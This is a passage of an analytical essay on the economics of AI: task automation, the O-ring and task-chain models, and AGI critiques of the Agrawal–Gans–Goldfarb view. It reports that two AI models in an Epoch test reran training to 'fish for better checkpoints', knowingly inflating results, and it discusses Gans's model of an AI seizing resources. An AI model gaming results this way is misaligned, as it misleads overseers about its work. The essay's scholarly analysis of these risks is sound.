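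Start-ups provide the most direct evidence on redesign. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, in which those given information about how other firms had reorganised production around AI found 44 percent more uses for it. Evidently, even young firms that follow technology closely often did not know where AI could be used. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, found that firms built around AI had hierarchies half a seniority level flatter but comparable valuations, and that building AI into the product mattered more than adding tools to existing work. Valuations are investors' forecasts, however, and are weak evidence of productivity. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found productivity gains from AI investment and traced them to firm-specific knowledge that workers build up on the job.

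Individuals have moved faster than organisations. The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, a post by a company that sells assessments of jobs, cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3 percent of Americans and 16.3 percent of people worldwide used AI by the end of 2025. Use within jobs is patchier. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, combined a standard US list of about 18,000 work tasks with human ratings of what language models could speed up and Anthropic's records of what people did with its chatbot, Claude. The raters thought AI could at least halve the time needed for 44 percent of the tasks. The records showed AI carrying out 13 percent. (They cover only one company's chatbot, so the true figure is higher.)

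The Between Times are ending if adoption means that people use AI at work, but not if it means that firms have rebuilt themselves around it. According to the book, the large gains depend on this rebuilding.

### Why one automated task changes the others

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applied the same idea to a single job. In O-ring production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one bad task spoils the result. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes one over, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

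A simplified version has three tasks. The worker's quality on each task equals the share of the day they spend on it, and a machine's quality is always 0.3.

| Tasks automated | Worker's quality in each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.037 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 |
| Two | 1 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.09 |
| All three | – | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 |

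The machine is slightly worse than the worker was at every task, and yet two machines more than double output.

Gans and Goldfarb first show that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so looking at tasks one at a time is misleading. Here, giving a machine the first task doubles output, while giving it the last one cuts output by 70 percent. Indices that add up the share of a job's tasks "exposed" to AI don't account for these effects, and Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate how many workers will lose their jobs when tasks depend on each other.

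The second result is that automation can come in jumps even if machines improve smoothly. Suppose each machine costs 0.15, in units of output, and its quality is 0.6. One machine raises output to 0.15, which only covers its cost. Two raise output to 0.36 and leave 0.06 after costs, more than the 0.037 the worker produced alone. A firm that tried one machine would conclude that AI is unprofitable. At these prices the firm should buy no machines until their quality reaches about 0.58 and then buy two at once, which is a simple example of a system solution.

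The third result is that workers' income can rise under partial automation. In the table, the last human task becomes more valuable because the worker can spend the whole day on it and do it more than three times as well as the machine. A firm that replaced the worker at that point would lose 0.063 of output, more than the 0.037 the worker produced in total before automation.

This protection doesn't last if machines keep improving. With two machines of quality $q$, the worker adds

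$$q^2 - q^3 = q^2(1-q)$$

compared with full automation. The figure rises from 0.063 at $q = 0.3$ to a peak of 0.148 at two thirds, then falls to zero at $q = 1$, where the machine matches a worker who does nothing else. Better machines therefore make the worker more valuable for a while and then less so, and past that point the worker keeps the job only by costing less than a third machine. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. A reader of Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, put the warning to office workers more bluntly: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not."

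Even before that point, higher output per worker can reduce employment. Imas points out that a firm needs fewer workers if customers don't buy much more when its price falls. Imas also worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on standard indices of exposure. A long-haul driver's job is mostly one task, so the driver has little else to focus on once a machine can do it.

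Evidence for the focus mechanism is still scarce. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan goods and take payment, and who took longer over payments when they scanned faster. The experiment supported the idea that workers put more effort into the tasks that remain after automation. But checkout work is very different from legal strategy, the kind of work Gans has in mind. The Scaffold also treats an Anthropic estimate as confirmation of the O-ring model. In that estimate, AI's projected contribution to US productivity growth falls from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9 if tasks are complements. However, the lower figure assumes that tasks are complements, so it can't confirm that they are.

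### Evidence from chains of tasks

Demirer and colleagues give another reason why neighbouring tasks matter. In their model a person has to check AI's work, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last. They call such a run a chain. The expected time it takes is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where $t$ is the time for one attempt and check, and each $q$ is the chance that AI gets a step right.

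Suppose an analyst has to fetch some data and then write a report. Fetching the data by hand takes 5 minutes. AI gets it right 90 percent of the time, but checking the data takes 8 minutes, so using AI for this step alone takes an average of 8/0.9, or about 9 minutes, including retries. The analyst should therefore fetch the data by hand. Now suppose AI already writes the report, also with a 90 percent success rate and a 10-minute check. That takes 10/0.9, or 11.1 minutes on average. If AI also fetches the data, the same check covers both steps, and the average rises to 10/0.81, or 12.3 minutes. This adds 1.2 minutes, compared with 5 for fetching by hand, so AI should fetch the data even though the analyst is faster at that step alone.

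The data partly support this. Across similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it did the one immediately before or after. Whether it did tasks two places away made almost no difference. The model also implies that firms will use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered through the work. Demirer and colleagues reported this effect for occupations in the February 2026 version of the paper. In the October version they no longer detect it there, though they do find it in 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had written down. For occupations, they used a language model to estimate the order of the tasks, which may explain why the effect doesn't appear there.

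These findings are all associations. They support the claim, which Gans and Goldfarb share, that AI use depends on neighbouring tasks, but they don't test whether workers do their remaining tasks better. They also show how little redesign had happened. Runs of AI steps in occupations averaged 1.45 steps, so at least 55 percent were a single step, and a single step looks a lot like a point solution. However, the usage records date from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents now complete much longer pieces of work.

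### Where AI might differ from electricity

The comparison with electricity is awkward because everybody already knows how electricity turned out. A firm that gains nothing from AI may be at the bottom of a J-curve, or it may have bought something that doesn't work, and its accounts will look the same either way for several years. Without a deadline for gains to appear, the analogy offers only reassurance. Goldfarb gave a rough deadline when he said the aim of the book was to shorten the wait from 40 years to 10 or less.

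The wait may be shorter for AI. Large factories in 1891 paid more for electric power than for steam, while AI was quickly getting cheaper even before ChatGPT. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes a Stanford report that the cost of training an image classifier had fallen by 63.6 percent since 2018. Firms can also deliver software over networks they already have. If AI is spreading faster, the dip in productivity should be shorter, established firms as well as start-ups should show gains, and the runs of AI steps in ordinary jobs should grow well beyond 1.45. A rising number of chatbot users would be much weaker evidence, because it would show only adoption, and plenty of factories had already adopted motors by 1920.

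A deeper difference is that AI can suggest how to reorganise a firm, which an electric motor could not do. If its suggestions are good, the scarce knowledge that held factories back for decades might become easier to get. One could test this by repeating the start-up experiment with a third group of firms, which would get a plan from an AI system instead of examples from other companies, and comparing output per worker after a year or two. Even if the plans were good, the hardest part would remain, which is getting people to accept the change. If an AI system designed an excellent emergency department in an afternoon, the hospital would still need doctors to give up authority to nurses, and regulators to approve the change. Goldfarb said that getting approval for AI to replace a person in some medical processes could take ten years and billions of dollars.

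## A supply of machine geniuses and the charge that the view underrates AGI

The comparison with electricity assumes that AI will remain a tool that firms eventually learn to use. Some critics consider this assumption the weakest point of the cheap-prediction view. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, could supply judgment as well as prediction, in which case cheap prediction would have no human skill left to complement.

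Peter McCluskey (2019), an investor who reviews books on his blog, raised this problem in his review of *Prediction Machines*. He expected the division between machine prediction and human judgment to hold up well in the near future, but not for many decades. He thought a machine with enough data and computing power could automate most judgment by predicting what a person would say after analysing the situation carefully.

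A reader of Gans's blog had made much the same objection in 2016. The objection is strong because it doesn't depend on a new kind of machine, and the formal model simply assumes that only people can judge. The practical difficulty is that nobody has a record of what people would conclude if they thought carefully, only of what they did conclude, and careful people often disagree.

McCluskey also complained that the book dismissed the comparison with horses without a clear reason. Horses could still pull carts as well as ever after engines arrived, but engines made the work so cheap that it no longer paid for a horse's feed. If machines outdo people at all mental work, human wages could fall below the cost of food in the same way. McCluskey thought the authors didn't quite understand another argument they dismissed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a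 machine far cleverer than people could be deadly even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

More broadly, many people who worry about AGI, and some economists, complain that training in economics makes AGI harder to think about. Economists divide inputs into labour and capital, and tend to class AI as capital, like injection-moulding machines. But an AGI could found a company, learn a new trade or build more of itself. A growing population of workers finds more things to do, and a product gets cheaper as people make more of it. AGI would have both properties, so as it got cheaper it would do more work, which would make it cheaper still. Economists also think more about trade than about theft, although a strong enough party may do better by taking things than by buying them.

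This complaint is about economists in general and only partly fits the Toronto three. Gans has written a model of theft, and in 2025 the three modelled AI as a kind of worker, but none of these models includes the feedback loop. Defenders of economics reply that shortages of chips and electricity would slow the loop, and that the real disagreement is about what AI will be able to do.

### Gans on the paperclip machine

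About two years before McCluskey's review, Gans (2017) took Bostrom's argument seriously enough to model it in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He used a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every person and can always turn more resources into paperclips takes everything.

The AI starts with no strength, however, and has to acquire it. Gans ranks people by strength $s$ from 0 to 1. The person at strength $s$ holds resources $f(s)$, and reaching that strength costs the AI $c(s)$. If

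$$f(s) > c'(s)$$

at every $s$, each small increase in strength lets the AI seize more than the increase costs. It therefore carries on until it can rob the strongest person.

Gans then added two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and to gain strength it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip maker then has the same problem as its human owners, because a power-seeking AI would be stronger than it, would have a different goal, and would take its resources along with everybody else's. The paperclip maker would rather make some paperclips than none, so it leaves the power-seeker switched off. It can still switch on a research AI, which has no strength of its own and would avoid creating a power-seeker for the same reason.

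The paperclip maker might try to program the power-seeker to hand over whatever it seized. Gans thought this might fail, because the power-seeker could never be sure its job was finished and would keep gathering power in case it was needed. He was more worried about his assumption that the paperclip maker would need a specialist to gain power. If a single AI can learn to seize resources while keeping its original goal, the danger returns in full, and he said his paper couldn't settle whether this is possible. AI companies already train single models to do many different things, which is some evidence against the need for specialists. The paper gives a condition under which a paperclip machine would be safe, but little reason to expect the condition to hold.

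### Whether choosing an objective amounts to judgment

In October 2026 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu posted questions about AI on Twitter. Gans answered them and collected the exchange in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). One question was whose objectives AI systems serve. Gans repeated a point from *Prediction Machines*, that with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the score that training pushes a system to improve. He wrote that guardrails also reflect somebody's preferences, and that people who rate a model's answers during training impose their judgment on it. He conceded that a few people in AI labs are in this way pushing their choices onto everyone else, who may not notice the biases.

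All this can be true even if people don't supply the judgment in each decision. When the bank in the card-fraud example writes the cost of insulting a customer into its software, it knows what the figure is and where it will apply. But people who rate a chatbot's answers score only a sample of cases, and the trained model then weighs harms and benefits in a vast number of cases that nobody rated. If it does this badly, it is acting on a judgment that nobody made. Otherwise, it is in effect predicting what the raters would have said, which is close to what McCluskey proposed.

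It also matters little for wages that the judgment originally came from people. If a small group of raters supplies it once and machines reuse it everywhere, demand for everyone else's judgment could fall, rather than rise as the authors expected.

Acemoglu and Gans also disagreed about what to do when training goes wrong. Acemoglu called today's systems "distorted intelligence" because their designers can't fully specify what they want, so the systems meet their targets in ways nobody authorised. He would keep them within safe domains and treat them more like man-made pathogens than everyday tools. Gans replied that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, as in Bostrom's paperclip story. But he opposed confining them, because that would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few people. He admitted he was biased, since very cautious regulators would surely have forbidden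 his own start-up, All Day TA. He would rather deal with harms after they appear, and he is optimistic about this because people are distorted too and societies have learned to manage them.

The comparison with people is reasonable for harms that somebody can notice and repair, but it is much less reassuring about AGI. Societies can manage badly behaved people because no single person can overpower all the others. In Gans's own jungle model, nobody can manage an AI once it is stronger than every person. Waiting for harms to appear makes sense only if AI stays weaker than the people in charge, or restrains itself as the paperclip maker does.

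### Genius on demand

By 2025 all three economists were writing about the kind of machine their critics had in mind. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) asked readers to imagine an island of millions of geniuses who are expert at everything people do on computers, never stop working and accept modest wages. They still argued that judgment would decide who gains. In a study of call-centre staff, AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novice and low-skilled workers, with little effect on the most skilled. In the economists' view, good and bad agents differ mainly in how well they predict the best reply, and the machine now does that for both. They expected AI to widen the gaps between workers who differ in judgment. Their evidence for this was a study of scientists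 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but MIT said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in that study's data, so the claim about wider gaps needs new evidence.

Judgment almost disappears from the formal model that followed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, their chapter for the volume on transformative AI, place all questions along a line with one known answer in the middle. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, but uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance $d$ from the known one. A routine worker, such as a paralegal applying precedent, extrapolates from what is known. The resulting answer is worth

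$$1 - \frac{d}{q}$$

up to distance $q$. Beyond that, a guess would do more harm than good, so the worker doesn't answer. A small $q$ means that mistakes are expensive.

A genius works out the exact answer from scratch. (The authors' inspiration was a story about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was given a puzzle with a well-known shortcut and instantly summed an infinite series instead.) The effort rises with the square of the distance, so a genius's answer is worth

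$$1 - \eta d^2$$

where $\eta$ measures how costly new knowledge is to produce. Suppose $q$ is 0.25 and $\eta$ is 2 for human geniuses, while AI geniuses are somewhat less efficient, with an $\eta$ of 3. The furthest questions lie at distance 0.5.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
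| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Before AI arrives, human geniuses are scarce, and a manager sends them where they add most. Compared with a routine worker, a genius adds 0.38 at distance 0.1, 0.875 at 0.25 and 0.5 at 0.5. Geniuses are therefore most useful at the point where routine workers give up, not on the hardest questions. If there are enough geniuses for a fifth of all questions, they take those at distances between about 0.22 and 0.32. Routine workers answer the easier ones, and the harder ones go unanswered.

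Now an unlimited supply of AI geniuses arrives. In the short run the manager leaves routine workers where they are. A human genius beats an AI genius by only 0.06 at distance 0.25 but by 0.25 at distance 0.5, so the humans move to the furthest questions, from 0.4 outwards, and AI takes everything between 0.22 and 0.4. (The paper's formal proposition is muddled here. It keeps human geniuses within the range they already covered, which they would fill completely, leaving no room for AI. The result above follows from the manager's aim and matches the paper's abstract.)

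In the long run the manager reconsiders routine work as well, and AI takes all of it. In the abstract, Agrawal and colleagues write that this may happen if AI comes close to the efficiency of human geniuses. Their algebra is harsher. AI displaces routine workers completely whenever

$$\eta_{AI} \le \frac{1}{q^2}$$

which is 16 in this example, or eight times the human geniuses' figure. At 16, an AI's answers are worth nothing from distance 0.25 onwards, so it can't usefully answer a single question that was beyond routine workers. It still does everything within their range better than they do. If the figure were 20, routine workers would keep only the questions between 0.2 and 0.25, the hardest ones they can handle.

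The model has no wages and no price for computing, so routine workers can't keep their jobs by accepting less pay. The number of questions is also fixed. In the model, a genius's answer disappears after use, although in practice routine workers could extrapolate from it as a new known point. The authors regretted leaving out AI that works alongside people, which they thought might account for most of AI's value.

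They also left out most of what they used to call judgment. Everybody in the model already knows how bad a mistake would be, and the manager always knows which worker should get which question. They assume that a manager assigns the questions, and that assumption is the only reason AI doesn't take the manager's job in the model.

### Garicano on when people would become horses

The economist Luis Garicano commented on the model in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), written for the same volume. He thought that comparing the cost of a person and a machine was too simple, and asked what would still be scarce once AI was plentiful. It could be compute, the computing capacity that runs AI, or problems worth giving to AI.

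If compute is scarce, even people who know less than the AI can earn a wage, because each problem they solve saves machine time. If compute is plentiful but every job still needs a person for judgment, accountability or a physical act, human time limits output and all the income goes to labour. Pay becomes more equal, because deep knowledge adds less when everybody has a capable, free machine. Garicano put radiology in this group. People who know less than the AI lose their jobs only if compute is plentiful and the AI can work without a human. Most of the income then goes to whoever owns the scarce problems.

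But entrepreneurs can create more problems for AI to work on. To do so they have to turn a messy need into a clear task, find the data, check the result and settle who is liable. Let $C$ be the cost of all this for one task, let a solved problem be worth 1, and let $z_{AI}$ be the share of problems that AI solves on its own. If $C$ is below $z_{AI}$, new tasks are profitable, and entrepreneurs create them until compute is scarce again and earns

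$$z_{AI} - C$$

If AI solves 80 percent of problems and a task costs 0.3 to set up, compute earns 0.5 and people can earn a wage by saving compute. If a task costs 0.9 to set up, entrepreneurs stop creating tasks, compute earns nothing, and people who know less than the AI have no work. Humans therefore become "horses" only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available problems, and new problems are too expensive to define.

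This is a good answer to a model with a fixed stock of questions, but a weaker one to McCluskey. Garicano shows that wages would stay above zero, but the horses' problem was that their work was worth less than their feed. He also assumes that entrepreneurs can create any number of tasks, each with the same value and cost. Part of $C$ pays for people to decide what is worth doing, which is close to opportunity judgment. If AI took over that work, $C$ would fall and compute would stay scarce, so in Garicano's model automating this judgment could protect other people's wages.

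### A famous proof and a failed invention

In 2018, *Decomposing Decisions*, a chapter of *Prediction Machines*, claimed that AI offers prediction "and little else" and contrasted these prediction tools with AGI. Two results from late 2026 show how much that description now has to cover.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

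In the terms of *Genius on Demand*, this is clearly genius work, an exact answer far from anything known. It needed little payoff judgment, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is valid and nobody has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Mathematicians had also long agreed that the problem was worth solving, so the machine didn't have to find the opportunity. But they also wanted new ideas, which are harder to get. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

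Bostrom had used this problem in 2014 to illustrate his fears, imagining an AI that converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve it. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thought Yudkowsky might be right, but also that the ability behind the proof might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding.

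AI did much worse when it had to come up with its own approach. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) described a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

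Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This bears on Gans's claim about objectives, because people chose the objective, a higher score on a set of measures, but nobody chose to count a lucky run as a discovery. A human researcher with the same target would need the judgment to know that such a result is worthless, and that judgment didn't come from the target alone.

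It is less clear from the test whether the models lacked judgment in choosing ideas. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still couldn't match it, and neither could Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper, so some of the failure was in carrying ideas out. Models are also getting better at planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65 percent on a set of Epoch's real tasks, which included planning research projects.

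Anthropic has described a much larger role for AI in its own laboratory. According to The Decoder, it said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in incremental research. Choosing a direction is close to opportunity judgment, which the authors' 2025 work treats as a complement to AI. The few decisions left to people may be the ones all the others depend on, as in O-ring production, or they may just be the last to be automated. Counting decisions can't distinguish these cases, so Anthropic would have to let AI make the remaining decisions too and see how much worse the research became.
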